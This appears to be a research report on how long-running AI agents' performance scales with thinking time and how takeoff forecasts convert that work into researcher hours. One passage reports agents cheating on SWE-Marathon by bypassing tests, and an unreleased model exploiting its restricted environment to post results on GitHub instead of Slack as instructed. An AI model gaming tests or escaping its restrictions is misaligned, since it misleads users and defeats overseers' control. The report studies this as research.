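In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its code. It can read the documentation and run the original any number of times, but it has no internet access. It can check its version against visible tests while it works. About a third of the tests are hidden, so it can't pass by storing a table of correct outputs. Epoch AI counts an attempt as solved only if every output matches the original's exactly.

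Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $120 an hour and 40 hours a week, that labour would cost $9,600 to $81,600, so the model cost 0.3% to 2.6% as much. No model has solved gotree by the benchmark's strict rule, because even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, which covers a rarely used command.

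Across all 25 programs, Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. According to the MirrorCode paper, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, 17 of the programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. The models struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code.

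The run in The Decoder's title lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human help. Epoch AI says it was on one of the largest tasks but doesn't give its score. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks, so the run probably didn't get a perfect score, though it may have come close. It cost $5.70 an hour, compared with $18 for gotree. A cheaper model, slow generation or long waits for programs to finish could each explain the difference.

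These results don't show how a model's score rises with its budget. Attempts in the paper could use up to 1 billion tokens, or more on the largest programs, and had no time limit. Attempts for Epoch AI's current leaderboard can use up to 10 billion tokens but must end within seven days, which would have stopped the 19-day run. They also cover only the 15 larger programs, in fewer programming languages, and Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

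All the target programs are open source, so much of their code is probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore can't explain all the successes, but it may have made some of them easier. MirrorCode also gives the model an unusually good way to check its work, because it can run the original program and its own version on the same input and compare the outputs.

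### Long runs that mostly fail

Agents do much worse on SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 large software tasks such as writing a C compiler or building a working copy of Slack. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate that the tasks would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They gave agents 2 to 10 hours and ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task. No combination, including those with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

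The conditions differ more than the models do. Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours for gotree, longer than any SWE-Marathon task allows. SWE-Marathon's agents also usually had no original program to compare with, and their visible tests were less strict than the hidden ones.

The runs used 27.2 million tokens on average, including text that the model reread, and the longest used 877 million. But the median was 7.6 million, and the models wrote only about 0.5% of all the tokens, which is roughly 148,000 per run, or 25 minutes of writing at 100 tokens a second. By this measure, most of the runs involved little more thinking than a single hard mathematics problem.

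Runs that used more tokens didn't succeed more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. But a model that is stuck uses more tokens, so this doesn't show that a larger budget is useless, and the same is true of Bai and colleagues' study of software bugs. One agent got stuck making the same tool call 877 times in a row. Among runs with Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% for those with the least repetition to 3.2% for those with the most.

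### What the later hours added

The projection depends on whether a long run builds on its earlier work or just gives the model more chances to get lucky. *EdgeBench*, ByteDance's collection of 12-hour tasks with feedback, tests this directly on 17 tasks by comparing one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 on average, and the best of the shorter runs scored 36.1. Both approaches used the same total time, so the 6.9-point difference is good evidence that the model used what it had learned earlier in the run.

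One GPT-5.5 run shows how uneven this progress can be. The agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score noticeably. The biggest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, after the agent learned from feedback which part of the analysis was weakest, so a three-hour run would have missed it.

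Averaged over all 134 tasks, the scores rose more smoothly:

| Hours | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 27.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 29.0 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 31.0 |

Between 6 and 12 hours, Opus 4.8 gained 10.6 points per tenfold increase in time, GPT-5.5 gained 13.0 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 6.6. These rates are close to the 6 to 12 points that AISI measured on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. But Opus 4.8's rate had already slowed from 22 points between 2 and 4 hours.

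Five days is ten times 12 hours. If each model kept its latest rate, Opus 4.8 would reach about 62 after five days and GPT-5.5 about 61. The S-curve that *EdgeBench* uses, fitted to each model's published scores, gives lower forecasts of about 54 for Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5, gains of only 3 and 6 points. The same kind of curve also fitted the benchmark's 72-hour runs, so the lower forecasts seem more likely. However, those runs covered only 18 tasks, and *EdgeBench* cautions that a fitted ceiling isn't an absolute limit on performance.

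### From five minutes to five days

Five days is 1,440 times as long as five minutes, or about 3.2 tenfold increases ($\log_{10} 1{,}440 \approx 3.16$). At 6 to 12 percentage points per tenfold increase, a model would gain 19 to 38 points on a fixed test. If it scored 40% after five minutes, it would score between 59% and 78% after five days.

This assumes the straight line continues for all 3.2 steps, which is a strong assumption. A model that already scores 80% can't gain 38 points, and even one that starts at 40% may run out of problems it can solve. The *EdgeBench* forecasts suggest that the last step, from 12 hours to five days, could add as little as 3 points.

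Task length has no such upper limit. If the length of task a model can finish grows as its thinking time to the power of $c$, then 1,440 times as much thinking multiplies that length by $1{,}440^{c}$. The table uses three exponents from the earlier evidence on time horizons and an invented model that can finish one-hour tasks after thinking for five minutes:

| Exponent | Task length multiplied by | Longest task after five days | Thinking per hour of human work multiplied by |
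|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 113 | 113 hours, about three working weeks | 13 |
| 1/3 | 11 | 11 hours | 128 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 2 hours | 696 |

The highest exponent fits work where the model finds out whether it has succeeded and fails mostly because it runs out of budget. AISI's cybersecurity tasks are like this, and MirrorCode largely is too. The model can keep making progress and can tell when it has gone wrong, so extra time lets it finish.

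An exponent of one third fits work that the model can check but where it has already made the easy gains. The model still makes progress, but it spends a growing share of its time on failed attempts. Greenblatt used this exponent as an example of diminishing returns, and GPT-5's results on METR's software tasks imply a similar one.

An exponent of one tenth fits a model that has nearly stopped improving, either because it lacks a needed ability or because it submits its work too early. In METR's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quadrupling the token budget barely changed the time horizon. The exponent may also be this low for research that only experts can judge, but nobody has measured it.

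The exponent matters more than anything else in the calculation. Using the lowest exponent instead of the highest cuts the gain in task length by a factor of 55, while giving the model ten days instead of five would raise even the largest gain by a factor of only 1.6. What AI could do with a week to think therefore depends mostly on the kind of work.

The exponent probably won't stay the same over such a large increase either. AISI measured 0.65 over a 20-fold increase in tokens, or 1.3 tenfold steps, so the projection covers more than twice the range of the data. If the exponent were 0.65 for the first tenfold step, one third for the second and one tenth after that, the length of task a model can finish would grow about 13-fold, close to the middle row of the table. This is a more plausible guess than 113-fold for a typical checkable task, though the points at which the exponent falls are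 invented.

AISI's exponent would probably be higher if its token counts excluded text the model re-reads. A higher exponent would raise the top row further, but it wouldn't raise the estimate for a model that has stopped improving.

The two projections are also compatible. If accuracy falls by 20 points each time tasks become ten times as long, as in the earlier example, a gain of 19 to 38 points on a test is equivalent to handling tasks 9 to 79 times as long with the same accuracy.

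### How much one instance can write in five days

A model writes its tokens one after another, so its generation speed limits how much serial thinking fits into five days. At 100 tokens a second, it can write 30,000 tokens in five minutes and 43 million in five days. Running more copies doesn't raise that limit for any single copy.

Agents at work usually write more slowly than this. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists running times and output tokens for a test of 122 professional tasks. Assuming that both cover the same runs, dividing one by the other gives each agent's average rate, including the time it spent waiting for programs:

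| Model | Running time | Tokens written | Tokens a second | Tokens in five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 125 hours | 5.5 million | 12 | 5 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80 hours | 5.1 million | 18 | 8 million |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 157 hours | 10.2 million | 18 | 8 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 177 hours | 21.5 million | 34 | 15 million |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 61 hours | 8.5 million | 38 | 17 million |
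| Hunyuan Hy4 | 104 hours | 19.6 million | 52 | 23 million |

So 43 million tokens is better seen as a maximum for a model that never stops to wait, and 5 to 23 million as a realistic range for an agent. MirrorCode's 19-day run was probably slow as well. Desai and colleagues list a price of $25 per million written tokens for Opus 4.7. If the run used that model, its $2,600 cost would have covered at most 104 million written tokens, or 63 a second, even if reading had been free.

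If the model writes tokens equally slowly in both cases, it still writes 1,440 times as many in five days as in five minutes. But if it reasons without interruption at 100 tokens a second for the five minutes and does agent work at 18 tokens a second for the five days, it writes only 259 times as many, and the top estimate for the increase in task length falls from 113-fold to 37-fold.

Better hardware raises this limit slowly. Epoch AI has modeled how fast developers can run a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. The speed grows roughly as the cube root of the chips' memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can fetch stored data, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the bandwidth. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the speed. Speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, can double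 the speed without making answers worse. Delays in passing data between chips also limit how much a developer gains by splitting a model across more of them.

This makes serial thinking much harder to scale than parallel work. A company can run ten times as many parallel attempts by renting ten times as many chips. But for one instance to write ten times as much in five days, the company would need about 1,000 times the memory bandwidth, or a smaller or differently designed model.

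### What would break the projection

The projection treats the hundredth hour of work like the first, but mistakes accumulate. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each hour of making an error it never notices and that ruins the result. It has a 95% chance of avoiding such an error for five hours, but only a 30% chance for five days. Good checks therefore matter more as runs get longer. Desai and colleagues examined 526 failed SWE-Marathon runs and found signs of inadequate checking in all but two, which suggests that better testing could have exposed most of the faults before the agent submitted its work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests how mistakes accumulate by making an agent build for several hours at a time on code it wrote in earlier steps, so its old mistakes stay in the project.

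Some of the errors are deliberate shortcuts. In 13.8% of the SWE-Marathon runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, and in 10.2% it handed in work that bypassed the tests. The benchmark's defences caught every bypass that the researchers identified, but an ordinary customer might have mistaken some of them for finished work. More time also gives an agent more opportunity to get around restrictions. Clark describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to post its results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then used that weakness to post the results publicly on GitHub.

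Long runs also risk losing context. Opus 4.7 can read 1 million tokens at once, so 43 million written tokens would fill that space 43 times, not counting the files and test results the model has to read. The agent must therefore depend on summaries and notes for nearly everything it did earlier. In SWE-Marathon, none of the 71 runs in which one agent used its summariser passed, compared with 8.9% of that agent's other runs. That difference is too large to be chance, but runs long enough to need a summary may already have been more likely to fail.

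*EdgeBench* has better evidence, because it changed only how much text Opus 4.8 could read at once. On 42 tasks, the version with 1 million tokens led the version with 200,000 by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 points after 12. Both could keep notes and files. The lead didn't grow during the run, so the harm from forgetting doesn't seem to compound over half a day, though it might over five days.

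Five days of work may also contain much less than five days of thinking. In Karpathy's autoresearch project, training runs took up much of the two days. An agent that spends four of its five days waiting for experiments has one day to think, which is 288 times as long as five minutes. At the highest exponent, the gain in task length then falls from 113-fold to 40-fold. Faster generation would help little, but a model that thinks carefully about which experiments to run could need fewer.

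A newer model may do in hours what an older one needs days to do. On the *EdgeBench* tasks, Opus 4.8 scored almost as much after two hours (39.0) as GPT-5.4 did after 12 (39.3), though the two models came out only 12 weeks apart. Service interruptions may have lowered GPT-5.4's score somewhat. On a smaller set of 18 tasks where models made similar first attempts, leading models' two-hour gains rose about eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026. *EdgeBench*'s fitted trend is a doubling roughly every three months.

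If running times halved every three months, a five-day job would still be worth starting immediately, because waiting three months would cut only two and a half days from the run. Waiting would produce a result sooner only if the job would take today's model more than about four months. Someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do in an afternoon next year might also learn something by letting today's model work for a week.

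## How do takeoff forecasts turn thinking time into researcher time?

A takeoff forecast is a model of how fast AI capabilities would grow once AI does much of AI research. Most of these models borrow from economics, which relates technical progress to human research effort. To include an AI in such a model, a forecaster has to convert its work into effective researcher time, the hours a human researcher would need to produce what the AI produces in a given time.

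A benchmark score can't supply this directly, since a rise from 60% to 70% could be worth an hour of human work or a month. METR describes a general conversion. If $s_A(x)$ is the score an AI reaches with budget $x$, and $s_H$ is the same curve for people, the AI's work is worth

$$h = s_H^{-1}\bigl(s_A(x)\bigr)$$

which is the budget a person would need to reach the AI's score. The answer depends on the human curve as much as on the AI's. Suppose each tenfold increase in time adds 6 points to the AI's score and 12 points to a person's. Then 100 times as much thinking adds 12 points, which a person would gain from only ten times as much work. If human returns diminished just as fast as the AI's, 100 times as much thinking would be worth 100 times as much human work. METR's note takes the AI's curve to flatten sooner on most current tasks.

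### From clock hours to researcher hours

Suppose an agent runs for $H$ clock hours and spends a share $w$ of them waiting for experiments. It thinks for $(1-w)H$ hours, and at a steady speed the number of tokens it writes is proportional to that time. The length of task it can finish grows as the number of tokens to some power $c$. If it succeeds with probability $q$, and a failure is worth nothing, its effective researcher time is

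$$R = q\,h_0\left(\frac{(1-w)H}{H_0}\right)^{c}$$

where $h_0$ is the length of task, in human hours, that the model can finish after $H_0$ hours of thinking.

A hypothetical model finishes half of all ten-hour tasks after thinking for one hour, so that hour is worth 5 researcher hours. With $c$ at 0.65, 100 hours of uninterrupted thinking are worth 100 researcher hours. If the model spends half of that time waiting for experiments, the total falls to 64 researcher hours. Waiting reduces output by 36% rather than 50% because later hours of thinking add less than early ones.

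The exponent matters much more over large increases. With 1,000 times as much thinking:

| Exponent $c$ | Effective researcher time multiplied by | Value of an average hour of thinking, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | the same |
| 0.65 (AISI's cybersecurity tasks) | 89 | 9% |
| 1/3 (Greenblatt's example of diminishing returns) | 10 | 1% |

A company with 1,000 separate short tasks can avoid this loss by giving each task to a different copy of the model, which multiplies the labour by 1,000 whatever the exponent is. The exponent applies to work that must be done in sequence. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is therefore about how far AI research can be split into separate tasks.

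### One program in 14 hours

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours, a task Epoch AI believes would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 human hours. For this one successful task, each clock hour therefore corresponds to roughly 6 to 49 human hours.

The same run has a larger speed-up when measured in calendar time, which includes an engineer's nights and weekends. Finishing 2 to 17 calendar weeks of an engineer's work in 14 hours is a speed-up of 24 to 204 times. A forecast in which AI works "30 times faster than a human" should specify whether the comparison uses working hours or calendar time.

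Neither range is typical of research, because the model could check its work against the original program and nearly all of that work was correct. Its solve rate across MirrorCode was 56%. If it had the same chance of success on a program like gotree, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones but produced nothing useful, the average would fall to between 3 and 27 human hours per clock hour. That estimate is slightly too low, since most failures were near misses.

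Counting tokens alone gives a larger number. A commenter on *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a large model thinks 300 times faster than a person. The model writes 100 tokens a second all day, while the person is assumed to produce one token a second for eight hours. The commenter treats each model token as equal in value to a human one, and so leaves out the steps in the formula where most of the loss occurs.

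### What AI research itself looks like

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) measures the conversion on a real AI optimisation problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Answers from two prolific contributors imply that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounds this to $2,500 and compares it with what AI agents achieve for the same money. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement, with agents doing better on smaller budgets and people on larger ones.

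Six long agent runs gave horizons of $0 to $3,000. At $150 an hour, $3,000 is about 20 hours of a researcher's time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found none that held up when METR remeasured their final programs. METR judges that only about 70% of the best models' contributions were good enough for the project to accept.

A company can't get another 20 hours' worth by repeating a successful run. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once they have found those, a second run adds little, while people can still make progress. In the formula, the exponent falls towards zero once the agent has used up the ideas it can come up with.

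Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so those runs would have been only 10% to 30% cheaper if thinking had been free. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, but cheaper experiments wouldn't have raised the horizon much because the agents' curves had already flattened.

The estimate is rough because the human figure relies mainly on two interviews, though an AI judge's estimates were similar, and because the companies may have trained their models on this contest. The estimate also covers only agents working alone, and a researcher using an agent could do better than either one alone. Still, it directly compares humans and agents on work that resembles AI research, and it gives a much smaller value than the gotree run.

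### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. One of the model's main milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version forecast when this milestone would arrive by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons.

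The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of AI software. It divides coding into many tasks, and the labour on task $i$ is

$$G_i = L_i + \eta_i\,C_i$$

where $L_i$ is human labour, $C_i$ is the computing power that runs AIs on the task, and $\eta_i$ is the human labour that each unit of computing power replaces. $\eta_i$ is zero until effective compute reaches the level needed to automate the task, and then it grows as a power of effective compute.

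This formula has no term for how long an AI thinks. Doubling the computing power on an automated task doubles the AI labour, whether the extra compute is used to run twice as many agents or to make their chains of thought twice as long. Longer thinking also can't make a task automatable sooner, since automation depends only on effective compute. The effect of thinking time is included implicitly in $\eta_i$ and in METR's time horizons, which were measured at particular token budgets and used to calibrate the original model.

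The model later discounts coding labour heavily. It raises total coding labour to a power of about 0.5 because people and AIs working in parallel get in each other's way, so 1,000 times as much labour counts as 32 times as much. It then combines this labour with computing power for experiments. Its authors are very unsure how much experiments limit progress. Their 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to 201 times.

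A critic objected that users pay for gains from longer reasoning every time they run an AI model, so a company might build an Automated Coder in 2031 that it couldn't afford to use until 2035. One of the forecasting model's authors replied that the definition already requires an Automated Coder to do its work with 5% of the company's computing power. The forecast date would therefore be 2035, and the 2031 system would count as a very expensive imitation. The author also thought that most of the relevant recent gains hadn't come from longer thinking. If they had, the author would have assumed slower growth in time horizons.

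This reply works only if the time horizons behind the forecast came from affordable runs. Woodruff estimates that successful runs cost about 3% as much as human labour, which suggests the runs were affordable, at least for software.

The later updates rely less on time horizons. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, their preferred measure in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The full model puts an Automated Coder's uplift at 32 times, but they lowered this to 20 because the model leaves out AIs that complete coding tasks less efficiently than people do. This adjustment is the closest the forecast comes to correcting for thinking time.

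Measuring uplift, or how much AI speeds up engineers' work, avoids having to convert tokens to human hours. Engineers already run their models for as long as seems worthwhile, and their speed-up reflects the result, including failures and waiting. But most of the data come from engineers' own estimates, which may be too high.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used an estimate of how fast AI is improving. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast from August, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human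 researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

That is a large change to base mainly on one estimate about one company. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If the figure were 1.3 and the same share were due to AI, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2 times.

### The models from Forethought, Epoch AI and METR

In their Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the point where AI can do all of AI research. They define this as AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which is equivalent to 900 researchers. The exponent on thinking speed is effectively 1, because an AI that thinks 30 times as fast counts as 30 researchers.

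However, they heavily discount the effect on progress. Their median estimate is that software would improve 8 times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, with a range of 2 to 32. If 900 times as much research labour gives 8 times the speed, the speed of progress grows as labour to the power of about 0.3. The discount accounts for the difficulty of working in parallel and the limited computing power for experiments, not for a loss from thinking longer.

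After that first jump, better software provides more AI labour, which in turn improves the software. If $S$ is the level of software, $L$ is AI labour and $C$ is computing power for experiments, which stays constant, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto \bigl(L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}\bigr)^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}, \qquad L \propto S$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on labour relative to experiments, $\lambda$ is the discount for parallel work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates if $r = \lambda\alpha/\beta$ is greater than 1. Davidson and Houlden put $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

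Thinking time enters implicitly in two places. First, they count methods such as o1's long reasoning as software, so learning to use thinking better raises $S$. Second, $L$ doubles whenever $S$ doubles, but they don't specify whether the gain goes into more AIs, faster ones or better ones. In their example, a millionfold gain turns 30,000 AIs thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. That is only 4,000 times as much thinking, so the remaining factor of 250 must come from better thinking.

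Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the whole economy and divides computing power between training models and running them. It represents inference compute only as a total, so it doesn't distinguish between running a few AIs for a long time and running many AIs briefly. Like the AI Futures Model, GATE ties task automation to effective training compute.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is the most compact forecast, with 8 parameters to the AI Futures Model's 33. It assumes that human labour on the tasks AI can't yet do is the bottleneck. If AI has automated 90% of the tasks, people can put ten times as much effort into the other 10%, and how long the AIs think about the automated tasks makes no difference. Most of the model's simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

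### Do logarithmic returns imply a slower takeoff?

*COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* argues that they do. Its discussion summarises the pattern as

$$\text{performance} = \log(\text{training compute}) + \log(\text{test-time compute})$$

Under this formula, giving a model 100 times as much thinking has the same effect as training its successor with 100 times the compute. Each new ability would therefore appear first in an existing model at very high cost and become cheap later. Developers would have time to study it, and the first AI able to do research would be too expensive to run in large numbers. "Slow" here means that AI moves gradually from below human ability to far above it, though this could still start earlier because longer thinking brings forward the first human-level results.

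Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a model needs 100 times as much compute per task to reach a given level, a company can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips, or the same number of copies, each 100 times slower. The same 100-fold increase would cut Davidson and Houlden's starting point from the equivalent of 900 researchers to 9. With the exponent of 0.3 implied by their median, progress would start at about twice the recent rate instead of 8 times.

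The most common reply is that research results accumulate. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that science advances at "a linear and not logarithmic speed" because people break hard problems into easier ones and keep the results. A project made of 100 one-day problems takes 100 days, and the hundredth day is as productive as the first. Logarithmic returns apply to a single problem that nobody can break down. On this view, an AI that thinks 300 times faster than a person could lose much of that advantage and still work faster than a person.

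The same commenter doubts that very long thinking would help much on a single problem, because a person who has failed to solve one in 20 years will rarely solve it in 40. Someone replied that human experience covers too narrow a range to show this, since a whole career is at most 1,000 times as long as a two-hour attempt. But a 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, or 40,000 times as long as that attempt. Human experience therefore does include very long efforts, and it gives some support to the idea that more thinking eventually stops helping.

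Accumulation is a good reply for work that can be checked piece by piece, but a weaker one for the NanoGPT contest, where agents could keep every improvement they found and still stopped finding new ones.

Another reply is that better models raise the whole curve of performance against thinking time. If performance depends on the logarithm of compute, a new design that is 100 times as efficient improves performance as much as 100 times the thinking, and it does so on every task. The author who defended the AI Futures Model made a similar point with METR's data. GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of around ten minutes, while GPT-5 passed two hours, so no practical amount of thinking would have let GPT-4o catch up. This seems right, and it counts against the claim that developers could preview each new model by running the old one for longer.

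Training might also let a model answer just as well without thinking as long. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer lets a model think at length, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeats the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. The final network was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is about the level of a professional. The best human players were rated a little over 3,000. Ord warns that the cycle may stall quickly in language models and that, as of October 2025, no lab was known to have made it work for them.

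In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord adds that what companies can serve and customers can afford will limit growth through longer thinking. A participant asks whether the value of the work might grow exponentially too, since finishing a task twice as long could be worth more than twice as much. Such growth is plausible for research, where one important result can justify a very large bill, but nobody in the thread offers data.

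The original argument also confuses accuracy with human hours. Takeoff models use human hours, and a logarithmic gain in accuracy can become a power law in task length. At AISI's exponent, a thousandfold increase in thinking is worth 89 times as much human work, which is far less than proportional but also far from logarithmic. Tillman expects models that keep improving past their training length to speed up the most impressive capabilities. Diminishing returns therefore justify crediting long runs with less labour, but they are a weak reason by themselves to expect a slow takeoff.

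### Which assumption moves the forecast most?

For the date of automation, the size and growth of uplift matter far more than any correction for thinking time. The August update includes a simple model in which uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. With Kokotajlo's median settings, uplift is 2 times now, doubles every 5 months on this measure, and has to reach 20 times. Changing one setting at a time gives these dates:

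| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4, from an Anthropic survey | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | April 2030 |

Correcting for less efficient AIs moves the date by four months, while the two values for present uplift give dates more than two and a half years apart. The shape of the trend mattered even more in the original version, which relied on time horizons. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, assuming plain exponential growth in horizons instead of accelerating growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

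After automation, the return on extra AI work becomes much more important. Suppose Davidson and Houlden's AI labour grew as $S^c$ instead of in proportion to $S$. Progress would then accelerate only if $r \times c$ were greater than 1. They spread their probability for $r$ evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives:

| Exponent $c$ | $r$ needed for acceleration | Chance that progress accelerates |
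|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 58% |
| 0.65 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 1/3 | 3.0 | 8% |

The lower rows apply fully only if a company spends all its software gains on longer thinking. It could instead run more copies, which $\lambda$ already discounts, or get smarter models, for which Davidson and Houlden adjust $r$. The true exponent for AI research is therefore probably higher than the one for a single long chain. But a forecast with an exponent of 1 assumes that companies will always find equally productive uses for extra AI labour, which didn't happen in the NanoGPT runs.
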